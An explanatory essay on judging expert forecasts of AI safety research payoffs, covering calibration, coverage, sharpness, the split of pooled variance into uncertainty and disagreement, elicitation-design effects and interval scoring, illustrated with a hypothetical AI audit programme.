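# Judging Expert Forecasts of AI Safety Research Payoffs: Calibration and the Width of Uncertainty Intervals

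## What an expert's interval says and what it means to trust it

Organisations that fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) use experts' forecasts of what a research programme will achieve to decide which programmes to support. They may ask each expert for a low, a middle and a high estimate. Suppose a funder is considering a three-year programme to improve safety audits of AI models. Auditors practise on test models in which colleagues have planted faults, and at present they find only some of the faults. The funder asks two experts how many percentage points the programme would add to the share that auditors find. Both give a middle estimate of 20 points, but one gives low and high estimates of 16 and 24, and the other gives 5 and 45. The funder should not trust the narrow forecast just because that expert seems to know more, or the wide one just because that expert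 seems more honest.

### What the funder wants to know

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through people's misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities and trying to trace how they arrive at their answers. A programme's payoff is what it achieves that would not have happened without it. For example, if audits improve by 20 points with the programme but would have improved by 12 through work elsewhere, the payoff is 8 points.

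Funders use "payoff" to mean different things. It may be a reduction in risk, as when a programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. It may be a method that works to some standard, such as a better way to audit models, or a milestone, such as a successful audit of a leading model by the end of 2028. Whether anyone can check the forecast depends on which meaning the funder uses. Nobody can observe a reduction in risk directly, and whether or not a catastrophe happens, the outcome won't show whether the risk fell by a tenth of a percentage point or a whole point. Auditors can measure a method's detection rate, but they can only estimate what the rate would have been without the programme. A milestone is the easiest to check, but it is often the least closely related to what the funder cares about.

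*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, lists defining the quantity clearly among the steps that every method of asking experts for probabilities requires. Grantmakers find this hard. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that most forecasting questions at his organisation, the funder then known as Open Philanthropy, were imprecise. The factors that mattered most to a grant decision were nearly impossible or far too resource-intensive to define precisely, and staff wrote the questions quickly while filling in a template.

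Funders turn to experts because the evidence they would prefer does not exist yet. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get experts to state their beliefs about an unknown quantity as probabilities or percentiles. In the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. The paper behind that talk, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), reserves elicitation for cases where even the best available research leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision. A funder that could run a quick pilot of the new audits should probably do so before polling experts.

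### The numbers in an interval

"Low" and "high" have no definite meaning until the funder ties them to percentiles. The 10th percentile, or p10, is the value the expert thinks the outcome has a 10 percent chance of falling below. The p50 (the median) and p90 work the same way for 50 and 90 percent. If the 5 in the wide forecast is a p10, the expert sees a one in ten chance that the programme adds less than 5 points. An uncertainty interval is the span between a low and a high percentile. The span from p10 to p90 is an 80 percent interval because it leaves out 10 percent at each end.

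An expert who interprets "low" as "about the worst I can imagine" may give something closer to a 1st percentile. For a belief shaped like a bell curve, the span from the 1st to the 99th percentile is about 1.8 times as wide as the span from p10 to p90. Two experts with identical beliefs can therefore give very different ranges, so the funder should check that both answered the same question before comparing 16–24 with 5–45.

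The relative uncertainty range is the width of the interval divided by the median, (p90 − p10) / p50. For the narrow forecast it is (24 − 16) / 20, or 0.4, and for the wide one (45 − 5) / 20, or 2. The ratio can be used to compare quantities in different units, such as the price of a solar panel and a detection rate. It is unreliable when the median is near zero, which is not rare in AI safety. If an expert thinks a speculative programme is more likely than not to achieve nothing, the median is zero and the ratio is undefined.

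An interval describes one person's uncertainty. Disagreement is the spread between different experts' central estimates, so medians of 10, 20 and 40 points show a lot of disagreement even if each expert is nearly certain. The two experts in the example have the same median, so they do not disagree in this sense. An expert's estimate also depends on the funding scenario, which is the research budget that the funder asks the expert to assume, say 2 million or 10 million dollars a year. Experts on energy technology gave relative ranges about as wide under larger budgets as under smaller ones.

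### Calibration, coverage and discrimination

Calibration means that events given a probability p happen a fraction p of the time (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*). An expert who assigns 70 percent to each of 50 milestones is well calibrated if researchers reach about 35 of them.

Coverage is the share of an expert's intervals that contain the outcome. If an expert gives twenty 80 percent intervals, 16 should contain the outcome. If only 8 do, coverage is 40 percent and the expert shows overprecision, a form of overconfidence in which intervals are too narrow. Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, instead uses a "surprise index", the share of outcomes that fall outside a 98 percent interval, which should ideally be 2 percent. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overprecision from overestimating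 one's own performance and from ranking oneself too high among others. A research team can be far too hopeful about its own programme and still give an interval wide enough to contain the disappointing result.

Coverage is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single outcome is weak evidence about an expert's calibration. If the audit programme adds 30 points, the result falls inside the wide interval and outside the narrow one. But the narrow interval could still have come from a perfectly calibrated expert, whose 80 percent intervals miss the outcome one time in five.

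Someone who knows nothing can also have a good calibration record. Muehlhauser gives the example of a forecaster who puts 50 percent on heads for every toss of a fair coin. An expert could do something similar with intervals by answering "0 to 100 points" for four programmes in five and giving an obviously wrong range for the fifth, which would produce exactly 80 percent coverage. Yaniv and Foster (1997) report in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that some of their students proposed a similar strategy, answering 95 percent of the questions with a range like "zero to one billion".

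Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* uses tornadoes as an example. A forecast that is just as likely to predict a tornado whether or not one occurs has little discrimination. Suppose 10 of 20 research programmes succeed. An expert who gave 40 percent to each success and 20 percent to each failure discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. If another expert gave 50 percent to all 20, that expert is calibrated but does not discriminate at all. The miscalibrated expert is more useful, because a funder can rescale the 40s and 20s after seeing a few results, but cannot rank the programmes by adjusting twenty identical answers.

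### As sharp as calibration allows

Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. The narrow forecast, at 8 points wide, is five times as sharp as the wide one, at 40. A forecast can be sharp even if it is wrong, as JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group on weather forecasts, points out.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue that a forecast should be as sharp as it can be while staying calibrated. Sharpness should therefore be used to rank only forecasters who are calibrated.

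Their simulation illustrates this with artificial forecasters. Each of 10,000 rounds starts with a number μ drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is μ plus random noise, also with variance 1. μ stands for everything anyone could know beforehand, such as the present state of the atmosphere. The "ideal" forecaster knows μ, so only the noise remains uncertain, and its 90 percent interval is μ ± 1.645, which is 3.29 wide. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run pattern of outcomes, which has variance 2, so its 90 percent interval is 0 ± 1.645 × √2, or 4.65 wide. Two further forecasters have built-in errors.

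| Forecaster | Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Knows μ and uses it | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | Ignores μ, gives the long-run pattern | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Blends the ideal forecast with a copy shifted up or down by 1 | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | Passes each forecast at random to one of three flawed students | 89.5% | 3.62 |

Coverage cannot tell the four apart. Width can, and it puts the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last.

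The bottom row shows that a panel can have excellent coverage even when none of its members is calibrated, which is a problem for anyone who judges a panel of experts by its pooled record. One of the three students aims half a unit too high, one aims half a unit too low, and one gives intervals 30 percent too wide. Their individual coverage rates are roughly 86, 86 and 97 percent, and the average is close to the 90 percent that a calibrated forecaster would have.

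*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) cites Mitchell and Wallis as evidence that not everyone accepts the principle of using sharpness as a further criterion once forecasts are calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that the sharpest calibrated forecast is the ideal one. They also showed that under weak definitions of calibration, a forecaster can be sharper than the ideal, and so sharper than the facts justify. According to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020), Tsyplakov proved the principle in 2011 after some clarification of what it claimed. The result requires a strong form of calibration, in which outcomes match the forecast within every group of identical forecasts, not just on average over all of them. *Radar Maxima* (2025), on heavy rain, still gives the principle as the objective of probabilistic forecasting.

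### Two meanings of "informative"

A funder that asks how informative an interval is may want to know how far it narrows down the outcome, whether its width indicates how large the error will be, or both. An expert can do well on one and badly on the other.

Statisticians usually call an interval informative when it is narrow. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), for instance, treats sharpness and informativeness as the same thing. Yaniv and Foster illustrate the idea with three guesses at next year's inflation: "5%", "4–6%" and "2–20%". The last is the most likely to be right, but it would be little help in choosing a mortgage.

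Another proposal is to treat an interval's width as a signal of error. Under this proposal, an expert who gives an 8-point interval for one programme and a 40-point interval for another is telling the funder to expect a larger error on the second. The signal comes from how one expert's widths vary between questions, so a single interval provides it only if the funder knows how wide that expert's intervals usually are.

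An interval can be trustworthy in one of these two senses but not the other. The ideal forecaster in the simulation gives intervals as narrow as calibration allows, but they are all 3.29 wide, so their width doesn't indicate which forecasts will have the largest errors. Real people can show the reverse pattern. The 95 percent intervals of Yaniv and Foster's respondents contained the truth only 43 percent of the time, but width and error had an average correlation of 0.76. Part of that correlation may come from differences between the questions, since a question about a height in feet tends to produce both a wider range and a larger error than one about a date in years. If width really does track error, a funder could use such intervals to identify the least reliable estimates without believing that the intervals contain the truth 95 percent of the time.

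### What the width leaves open

The width of the interval from 5 to 45 may be justified. The gain may depend entirely on whether the audit technique still works on larger models, which nobody knows yet. An honest expert would then have to give a wide range, even though it does little to help the funder choose between this programme and a rival with an expected gain of 15 points. But an expert who has not read the proposal and wants to avoid being wrong could give the same range.

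The interval from 16 to 24 is just as ambiguous. The expert who gave it may have run the technique on similar models and seen gains cluster around 20 points, which would make this forecast much more useful than the other. Or the expert may have imagined only one scenario, in which everything goes to plan. Both experts could even be calibrated, as the ideal and climatological forecasters are, if one has information that the other lacks.

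How much the width matters also depends on the decision. JWGFVR distinguishes the quality of a forecast from its value to the person who uses it. If the funder will pay for any gain above 4 points, the wide forecast puts the chance of success above 90 percent, and a narrower interval would not change the decision. If the funder needs a gain of at least 20 points, the narrow forecast still gives only an even chance of success.

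## Finding out why an interval is wide

A funder that asks several experts about the audit programme will probably combine their forecasts into one. The combined interval can be wide because every expert is unsure, or because each is fairly sure of a different answer. The width of a single expert's interval also depends partly on things that have little to do with the programme, such as whether the expert filled in a web form or talked to an interviewer.

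### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities that the experts give to each outcome. Statisticians call the result a linear pool. As Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, explains, the variance of the pool (the square of its standard deviation) has two components. One is the average variance of the experts' own distributions, which measures their uncertainty. The other is the average squared distance between the experts' means and the pool's mean, which measures their disagreement:

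total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

An example shows why the two parts add up. One expert expects the audit programme to add 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5, so this expert's expected squared distance between the outcome and 10 is 5², or 25. If the whole panel's mean is 20, the same expert's expected squared distance from 20 is 25 + (20 − 10)², or 125. The pool's variance is the average of this second figure over all the experts.

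Suppose the other two members of this panel expect 20 and 30 points, also with standard deviations of 5. Their figures are 25 and 125, so the pool's variance is (125 + 25 + 125) / 3, or 91.7, and its standard deviation is about 9.6. A second panel of three experts who all expect 20 points with a standard deviation of 9.6 has the same pooled spread, but none of it comes from disagreement. The percentiles in the table assume that each expert's belief follows a bell curve.

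| | Divided panel (10, 20 and 30) | Agreeing panel (20, 20 and 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the individual variances | 25 | 91.7 |
| Variance of the individual means | 66.7 | 0 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Pooled p10 to p90 | 7 to 33 | 8 to 32 |
| Lowest to highest median | 10 to 30 | 20 to 20 |
| Middle expert's own p10 to p90 | 14 to 26 | 8 to 32 |

A funder that saw only the pooled p10 and p90 could hardly tell the panels apart, but it should respond to them differently. In the divided panel, the expert who expects a gain of 10 points puts the chance of 20 or more at about 2 percent, while a colleague puts it at 50 percent. Any outcome will be at least two standard deviations from what one of the three expected. The funder should ask the experts to explain their numbers to each other, because one may know about a failed trial the others missed.

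They may also have understood the question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a large panel of AI experts, had to drop a question about the use of AI in school classrooms because forecasters read it in opposing ways. If experts still disagree after they have cleared up misunderstandings and shared what they know, the funder may do best to back more than one approach. Anadon, Baker and colleagues (2016) draw that conclusion for energy research in *Too Early to Pick Winners*.

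The agreeing panel would gain much less from a discussion. A fourth expert with the same view would not change the spread. The funder needs information that nobody on the panel has. It could run a small pilot to get it, or pay for the first year and decide on the rest once results come in.

Low disagreement doesn't show that the panel is right. Three experts who rely on the same flawed benchmark will agree and make the same error. The shares also depend on how one measures spread. Krüger shows that similar splits exist for a whole family of uncertainty measures, which need not give the same percentages as the variance.

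### How much AI experts disagree

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applied this split to forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, known as LEAP, and surveys its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy about once a month. On many questions, each expert gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers, mixed the curves into one pooled distribution, and divided its variance into the two components.

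Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49 percent of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51 percent from disagreement between experts. A funder that compared only the experts' central estimates would therefore miss about half of the variation, and one that consulted a single expert would miss the other half.

The split differs between questions. Disagreement accounted for 47 percent of the variation in forecasts of driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips. In forecasts of the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement accounted for 59 percent for 2027 and 2030 and 52 percent for 2040. Members of the public, who answered the same questions, disagreed more relative to their stated uncertainty, which made up only 37 percent of the total.

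The split between individual uncertainty and disagreement can also change with the year being forecast. When experts forecast the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance due to individual uncertainty fell from 65 to 53 percent. These figures imply that a typical expert's own standard deviation grew from about 4.6 to 16 points, and that disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of the experts' means, grew proportionally more, from about 3.4 to 15.

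These percentages are uncertain because variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, and LEAP collected no estimates below the 25th percentile or above the 75th. Values outside that range come from fitted curves, and Murphy and colleagues warn that results may be less reliable in the tails. If the experts thought extreme outcomes were more likely than the curves imply, their own uncertainty would make up more than 49 percent of the variance.

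### Why a range of medians is not an interval

Surveys often report only the spread of experts' central estimates. On the work-hours question for 2030, the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9 to 30 percent, meaning that a quarter of the experts gave a median of 9 percent or lower and a quarter gave one of 30 percent or higher. A reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the experts see a 50 percent chance of an outcome between 9 and 30 percent. Murphy and colleagues note under their charts of such ranges that these "are not confidence intervals".

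A range of medians leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. In the agreeing panel, each expert sees a one in five chance that the gain falls below 8 points or above 32. But all three medians are 20, so the range has zero width, and a survey that reported it would seem to show near certainty.

Averaging the experts' own percentiles has the opposite fault. It shows how unsure a typical expert is but ignores the differences between experts' central values. On the work-hours question, the median 25th percentile was 9 percent and the median 75th percentile was 28 percent, a span of 19 points. The pooled distribution includes both sources of spread, and its middle half ran from 7.3 to 34.6 percent. That is 27 points wide, compared with 21 for the range of medians.

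The range of experts' medians is a poor guide to how uncertain the experts are. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) compares disagreement with individual uncertainty in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who give both point forecasts and probabilities for growth, inflation and unemployment. The relationship was too weak to matter economically, in both calm and volatile periods. A funder that wants to know how unsure its experts are therefore has to ask each of them for an interval.

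The pooled range describes the panel's beliefs more fully than the other two, but it is not necessarily the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated forecast.

### How the method of asking changes the width

After setting disagreement aside, the funder still has to explain why one expert's interval is wider than another's. The largest body of evidence comes from energy technology. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants. Four research groups, at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Massachusetts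 and the Italian institute FEEM, ran the elicitations between 2007 and 2011.

Most experts answered for more than one research budget, and many for several versions of a technology, so the dataset has 742 observations. Each consists of a p10, a p50 and a p90, which the researchers converted to 2010 dollars per kilowatt-hour. The p10 is the optimistic end because these are costs, whereas for a gain in audit performance it would be the p90.

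For each observation, Nemet and colleagues calculated the relative uncertainty range, (p90 − p10) / p50. It averaged 0.87, so the typical 80 percent interval was nearly as wide as the median was large. The smallest value was 0.05 and the largest 57.5. To keep such extremes from dominating, they used the logarithm of the range in their regression, which estimates how the range varies with one factor while the others stay fixed:

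ln(relative range) = constant + in person + technology + affiliation + region + research budget + expert's own level + error

"In person" equals 1 if the expert answered in an interview and 0 if online or by post. The term for the expert's own level accounts for the fact that one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The research budget made almost no difference when the researchers pooled all five technologies.

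The coefficient for answering in person was 0.288, which means ranges from interviews were 33 percent wider (e^0.288 = 1.33). A relative range of 0.6 in an online survey would correspond to 0.8 in an interview. The effect was clear for solar power (37 percent) and nuclear power (58 percent) when each was analyzed separately. It was also large for carbon capture, but that estimate used only 18 observations. The evidence was weaker for biofuels, and the effect for electricity from biomass was small enough to be due to chance.

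Careless online surveys cannot easily explain the gap. Before giving estimates, experts in Harvard's online nuclear survey worked through material on bias and overconfidence, including a well-known chart of how badly scientists had judged their own errors in measuring the speed of light. They then gave their p90 and p10 before their p50, so that they would not anchor on a central guess. Finally, they had to imagine how the true cost could fall outside their range. Nemet and colleagues still think interviews work better, because an interviewer can ask follow-up questions and push an expert past a glib first answer.

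The researchers attribute most of the extra width to lower p10 values. Experts who answered in person gave more optimistic best-case costs for solar, nuclear and biofuels, and the researchers conclude that interviews make experts think of more technical possibilities, not more obstacles. This explanation is doubtful for nuclear power, which supplied nearly half of the observations. According to the supplement to the 2016 preprint by Nemet and colleagues, interviews were also associated with higher p90 values for nuclear power, and that effect was more than three times as large as the one on p10. However, only 16 of the nuclear experts answered in person, and two of them gave worst-case costs of $0.80 and $1.65 per kilowatt-hour, while median estimates averaged about 8 cents across the whole dataset. Those two answers may account for much of the rise in p90.

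For solar power, experts who answered in person also gave lower medians, and a lower median increases the relative range even when the interval is no wider in cents. With a p10 of 4 cents and a p90 of 12, the relative range is 1.0 if the median is 8 cents and 1.33 if it is 6.

Nobody randomly assigned these experts to an interview or a web form. Nemet and colleagues note that people who agree to a long interview may already hold broader views, in which case interviewing the others would not widen their intervals. Also, for four of the five technologies, Harvard's survey was the only one that experts did not answer in person, so anything else that set Harvard's surveys apart, such as their questions or the experts they recruited, would show up in the regression as an effect of interviewing. The exception is nuclear power, for which FEEM's survey was also remote. The researchers call for an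 experiment to test the result.

*Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports on an ecology study of bays in New Zealand that collected estimates from the same experts before and after a group workshop, which avoids the problem of who agrees to take part. The experts gave wider intervals after the workshop, though some of the change may have come from answering a second time.

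The experts also became more consistent with each other, so a workshop can change the sources of a pooled spread without changing its size. Suppose the divided audit panel meets, and afterwards its members expect 16, 20 and 24 points, each with a standard deviation of 9. The pooled variance is 81 + 10.7, or 91.7, the same as before the meeting. Most of the disagreement has turned into uncertainty that all three experts acknowledge, but a funder that tracked only the total would conclude that the meeting had achieved nothing.

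### Who answers, and about what

Academics gave relative ranges about 12 percent wider than experts from private companies did. Nearly all of this difference came from nuclear power, where academics' ranges were about 21 percent wider. For the other four technologies, the two groups' ranges were about equally wide. Ranges from experts in government and other public bodies were in between, but too close to those from company experts for the difference to be reliable.

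European experts gave ranges 12 percent narrower than American experts did, again mostly because of one technology, biofuels, where their ranges were about a third narrower. Nemet and colleagues suggest that Europeans had more recent experience with biofuels, and that people judge uncertainty from the examples that come to mind most easily. European experts do not seem to give narrower ranges in general. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of solar power alone, found that Europeans gave wider ranges in some versions of the analysis.

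Nemet and colleagues recommend a mixed panel, since experts in different places and jobs know different things. They rightly advise against recruiting American academics for their wider intervals.

The width of the ranges also varied by technology. Ranges were 17 percent wider for nuclear power than for solar power, 18 percent wider for biofuels, 19 percent wider for electricity from biomass and 63 percent wider for carbon capture. The researchers suggest that nuclear power and carbon capture had wider ranges because companies had built so few new plants. Experts on solar panels had a long record of falling prices to extrapolate from, while experts on carbon capture had very little. If the researchers are right, experts on a young field such as AI safety should give wide intervals even if they know all that is known about it.

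But part of the gap for carbon capture may come from what the researchers counted as cost. For solar power they used the full cost of each unit of electricity, and for carbon capture only the extra capital cost of adding it to a plant. Suppose an expert thinks capture will add between 1 and 3 cents, with a median of 2, to electricity that otherwise costs 6 cents. The relative range is 1.0 for the added cost and 0.25 for the total, although the expert's uncertainty is the same 2 cents. AI safety forecasts have the same problem. If the funder asks how many faults auditors will find in total if the programme runs, the relative range will be narrower than if it asks how many more they will find because of the programme.

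Together, these effects are moderate. According to the regression, an American academic answering in person gives a relative range about 70 percent wider than a European from industry answering online. The two forecasts for the audit programme, 16 to 24 and 5 to 45, differ in width by a factor of five, so the method of asking and the experts' backgrounds could explain only a small part of the gap. All the factors in the regression, including technology and budget, account for about 23 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the range. The rest of the variation may reflect what each expert knows, or just a habit of giving wide or narrow ranges. Rich and Tracy found such habits among the European Central Bank's forecasters, some of whom consistently stated more uncertainty than others across surveys.

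### Wider is not the same as more accurate

Nemet and colleagues treat the wider ranges from interviews as a sign that interviews reduce overconfidence. That is plausible, because people's intervals are usually too narrow, as Yaniv and Foster found with their respondents. But the meta-analysis measures only experts' stated confidence. Its forecasts are for 2030, so it has no outcomes to compare them with. If the experts surveyed online were already well calibrated, the interviews made the other experts' intervals too wide.

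Even if the extra width is an improvement, it may be too small. Suppose that experts who answer online give 80 percent intervals that contain the outcome only half the time, and that their errors follow a bell curve. Widening every interval by a third would raise coverage from 50 to about 63 percent, still short of 80. The researchers also believe that most of the extra width is at the low-cost end, where it doesn't help if a technology turns out more expensive than the expert expected.

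## Checking intervals against outcomes

A funder whose forecasts have come due can compare them with outcomes, which Nemet and colleagues could not do. It can count how often an expert's intervals contained the outcome and score each interval on both its width and any miss. It can also test whether the expert made larger errors on questions with wider intervals, which it needs to know before treating a wide interval as a warning.

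### Counting hits

The funder should decide which forecasts count before it looks at any outcomes, and then include all of them, because a list drawn up afterwards will probably favour the accurate ones. For each forecast, it should record whether the outcome fell below the p10, inside the interval or above the p90.

Suppose an expert gave twenty 80 percent intervals and 12 of them contained the outcome. Coverage is 60 percent when it should be about 80. To see whether bad luck could explain the gap, assume that the expert is calibrated and that the outcomes are independent of each other. The probability of exactly k hits is then

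P(k) = [20! / (k! × (20 − k)!)] × 0.8^k × 0.2^(20 − k)

Adding this up for every k from 0 to 12 gives 0.032, so a calibrated expert would do this badly or worse about 3 percent of the time.

That result is fairly strong evidence that a single expert is overprecise, although it doesn't mean there is a 97 percent chance that they are. The evidence is much weaker if the funder checked several experts and picked the worst. Among ten calibrated experts with 20 forecasts each, the chance that at least one gets 12 hits or fewer is 28 percent.

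Many experts whose intervals are too narrow also pass the same test. An expert whose intervals contain the outcome 65 percent of the time in the long run will still get 13 or more hits out of 20 in about 60 percent of cases.

With five forecasts, the test is almost useless. If a calibrated expert gives 80 percent intervals, two or fewer of the five will contain the outcome about 6 percent of the time, so two out of five would not be clear evidence of overprecision. An expert whose intervals have a true coverage of 50 percent will still get at least three right half of the time.

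The standard error of coverage, which measures how far coverage typically strays by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) for n independent 80 percent intervals. That is 9 percentage points for 20 forecasts and 4 points for 100. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study of how people learn to judge probabilities, notes that trainers often need 100 or more judgments to estimate one person's miscalibration. A funder that collects five forecasts a year from each expert would need 20 years to collect 100 from one expert. It could reach 100 sooner by pooling forecasts from several experts, but a pooled record can look well calibrated even if none of the experts is, as with Hamill's forecaster.

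The funder should also look at which side the misses fall on. A calibrated expert with 20 forecasts would have about two outcomes below the p10 and two above the p90. If the expert with 12 hits had four misses on each side, the intervals were too narrow. If all eight misses fell below the p10, the expert was consistently too hopeful, and the funder should lower the whole forecast instead of only widening the interval.

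### Outcomes that move together

The 3 percent figure holds only if the outcomes are independent, which is rare for forecasts about one field. Twenty forecasts about audit techniques might all depend on whether the next generation of AI models is better at hiding its faults. If it is, most of the forecasts will miss together, and the funder will have learned about only one surprise.

If any two hits have a correlation of ρ, the variance of coverage is

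[p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the hit rate is 4.8 times what it would be if the forecasts were independent. The 20 forecasts then carry about as much information as four independent ones, and the standard error rises from 9 points to about 20. A calibrated expert could easily end up with only 12 hits.

Epidemic forecasts illustrate the problem. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave four intervals, each of which they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the outcome. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside. But the four results are not independent, because deaths and infections are closely linked and both were much higher than most experts had predicted. Experts on the 2014 Ebola outbreak had instead predicted more severe outcomes than occurred.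 The intervals were too narrow in both cases, but someone who saw only one of the epidemics might conclude instead that experts are too optimistic, or too pessimistic, about disease.

Asking more people does not provide more outcomes to check their intervals against. Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, studied American economists' forecasts of annual growth and inflation for 1983 to 2010, which gives 28 outcomes for each variable however many economists replied. A funder learns more by asking about unrelated programmes and different years than by asking ten colleagues the same question.

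### Scoring width and misses together

Coverage ignores width, and it treats a near miss in the same way as a wild one. The interval score takes account of both. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

width + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome misses the interval

The second term is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For an 80 percent interval, α is 0.2, so each point of distance between the outcome and the interval adds 10 to the score.

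Suppose two experts forecast what percentage of planted faults auditors will find once the programme ends. One gives 40 to 60 and the other 20 to 90.

| Outcome | Score for 40 to 60 | Score for 20 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 70 |
| 65 | 20 + (10 × 5) = 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 20 + (10 × 20) = 220 | 70 |

If the outcome is 60, both intervals contain it and the narrower one scores better. At 65, the narrow interval misses by 5 points and the scores are equal, so precision can offset a small miss. At 80, the narrow interval scores far worse.

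With a penalty of 2/α, experts get the best expected score by stating the p10 and p90 they really believe. Suppose an expert raises the upper end of an interval by one point. This adds one point to the width, but reduces the penalty by 10 points if the outcome lands above the interval. The expected reduction is therefore 10 times the probability of that happening, which equals the added width when the probability is 10 percent. Raising the upper end improves the expected score until the probability falls to 10 percent and worsens it after that, so the best upper end is the expert's p90. By the same argument, the best lower end is the p10.

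An expert who departs from these values in either direction should expect a worse score. If the expert's belief follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 80 percent interval that matches this belief is about 26 points wide and has an expected score of 35. Halving the width raises the expected score to 44, and doubling it raises the score to 52.

The score also penalises an expert who gets exactly 80 percent coverage by answering "0 to 100 points" four times in five and giving an absurd range the fifth time. If each programme adds 20 points and the absurd range is 0 to 1, the four wide intervals score 100 each and the fifth scores 191, for an average of 118. An expert who answered 5 to 45 every time would have a lower, and therefore better, average of 40.

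Scores are in the units of the question, so if a funder averages them, a forecast in thousands of dollars will far outweigh one in percentage points. To compare experts fairly, the funder should have them answer the same questions, or divide each score by that of a simple baseline, such as the range of results from earlier programmes. A single large miss can also change which interval scores better. Across the three outcomes in the table, the interval from 40 to 60 averages 103 and the interval from 20 to 90 averages 70. Without the outcome of 80, the narrow interval would have the better average, 45 compared with 70.

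### How often experts' intervals miss

The largest body of evidence on experts comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which has asked economists about the US economy every quarter since 1968. Forecasters divide their probability among ranges, for instance 40 percent on growth between 1 and 2 percent and 30 percent on growth between 2 and 3 percent. Campbell and Moore's *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* compared 16,559 of these forecasts with what happened. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the forecasters were 53 percent confident on average but correct only 23 percent of the time. When they were 100 percent confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

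Confidence in a fixed range can be roughly converted into the coverage of an 80 percent interval. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs and errors both follow bell curves centred on the favoured range. If the forecaster is 53 percent sure of that range but right only 23 percent of the time, the errors are about two and a half times as large as the stated uncertainty implies. Their 80 percent intervals would then contain the outcome only about 40 percent of the time.

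Optimism does not seem to be the explanation. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a research summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, reports little evidence that the forecasters were biased in that direction. More experienced forecasters were right more often, but their greater confidence offset this gain, so experience did not solve the problem either.

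People in laboratory studies show the same tendency. Psychologists typically ask them for 90 percent intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile, and Moore and Healy report that these intervals contain the right answer less than half of the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, put the coverage at "as little as 50%". General knowledge questions are a poor substitute for questions in an expert's own field, but the COVID-19 study suggests that expertise helps only partly. Its non-experts, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, were less accurate and more overconfident than the experts.

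The averages from the economists' survey hide a large difference between long and short forecasts. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York divided each squared forecast error by the variance the forecaster had stated. The ratio should average one if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead, it was between two and four, so typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters implied. If errors follow a bell curve, 80 percent intervals would then contain between 48 and 64 percent of outcomes. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so forecasters were more accurate than they thought.

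These estimates are imprecise because so few years of data are available. For output growth, Del Negro could be confident that the ratio was above one only at horizons longer than six quarters, and for inflation he could not rule out good calibration at any horizon. But earlier work also found overconfidence. Clements found it for output growth more than a year ahead, and he cites a study of euro-area forecasters that found it for both growth and inflation one and two years ahead. At short horizons, Clements found underconfidence. When economists forecast the current year's growth in its fourth quarter, an interval of about half a percentage point on either side of their average forecast would have given 95 percent coverage, but their stated uncertainty implied about one point on either side.

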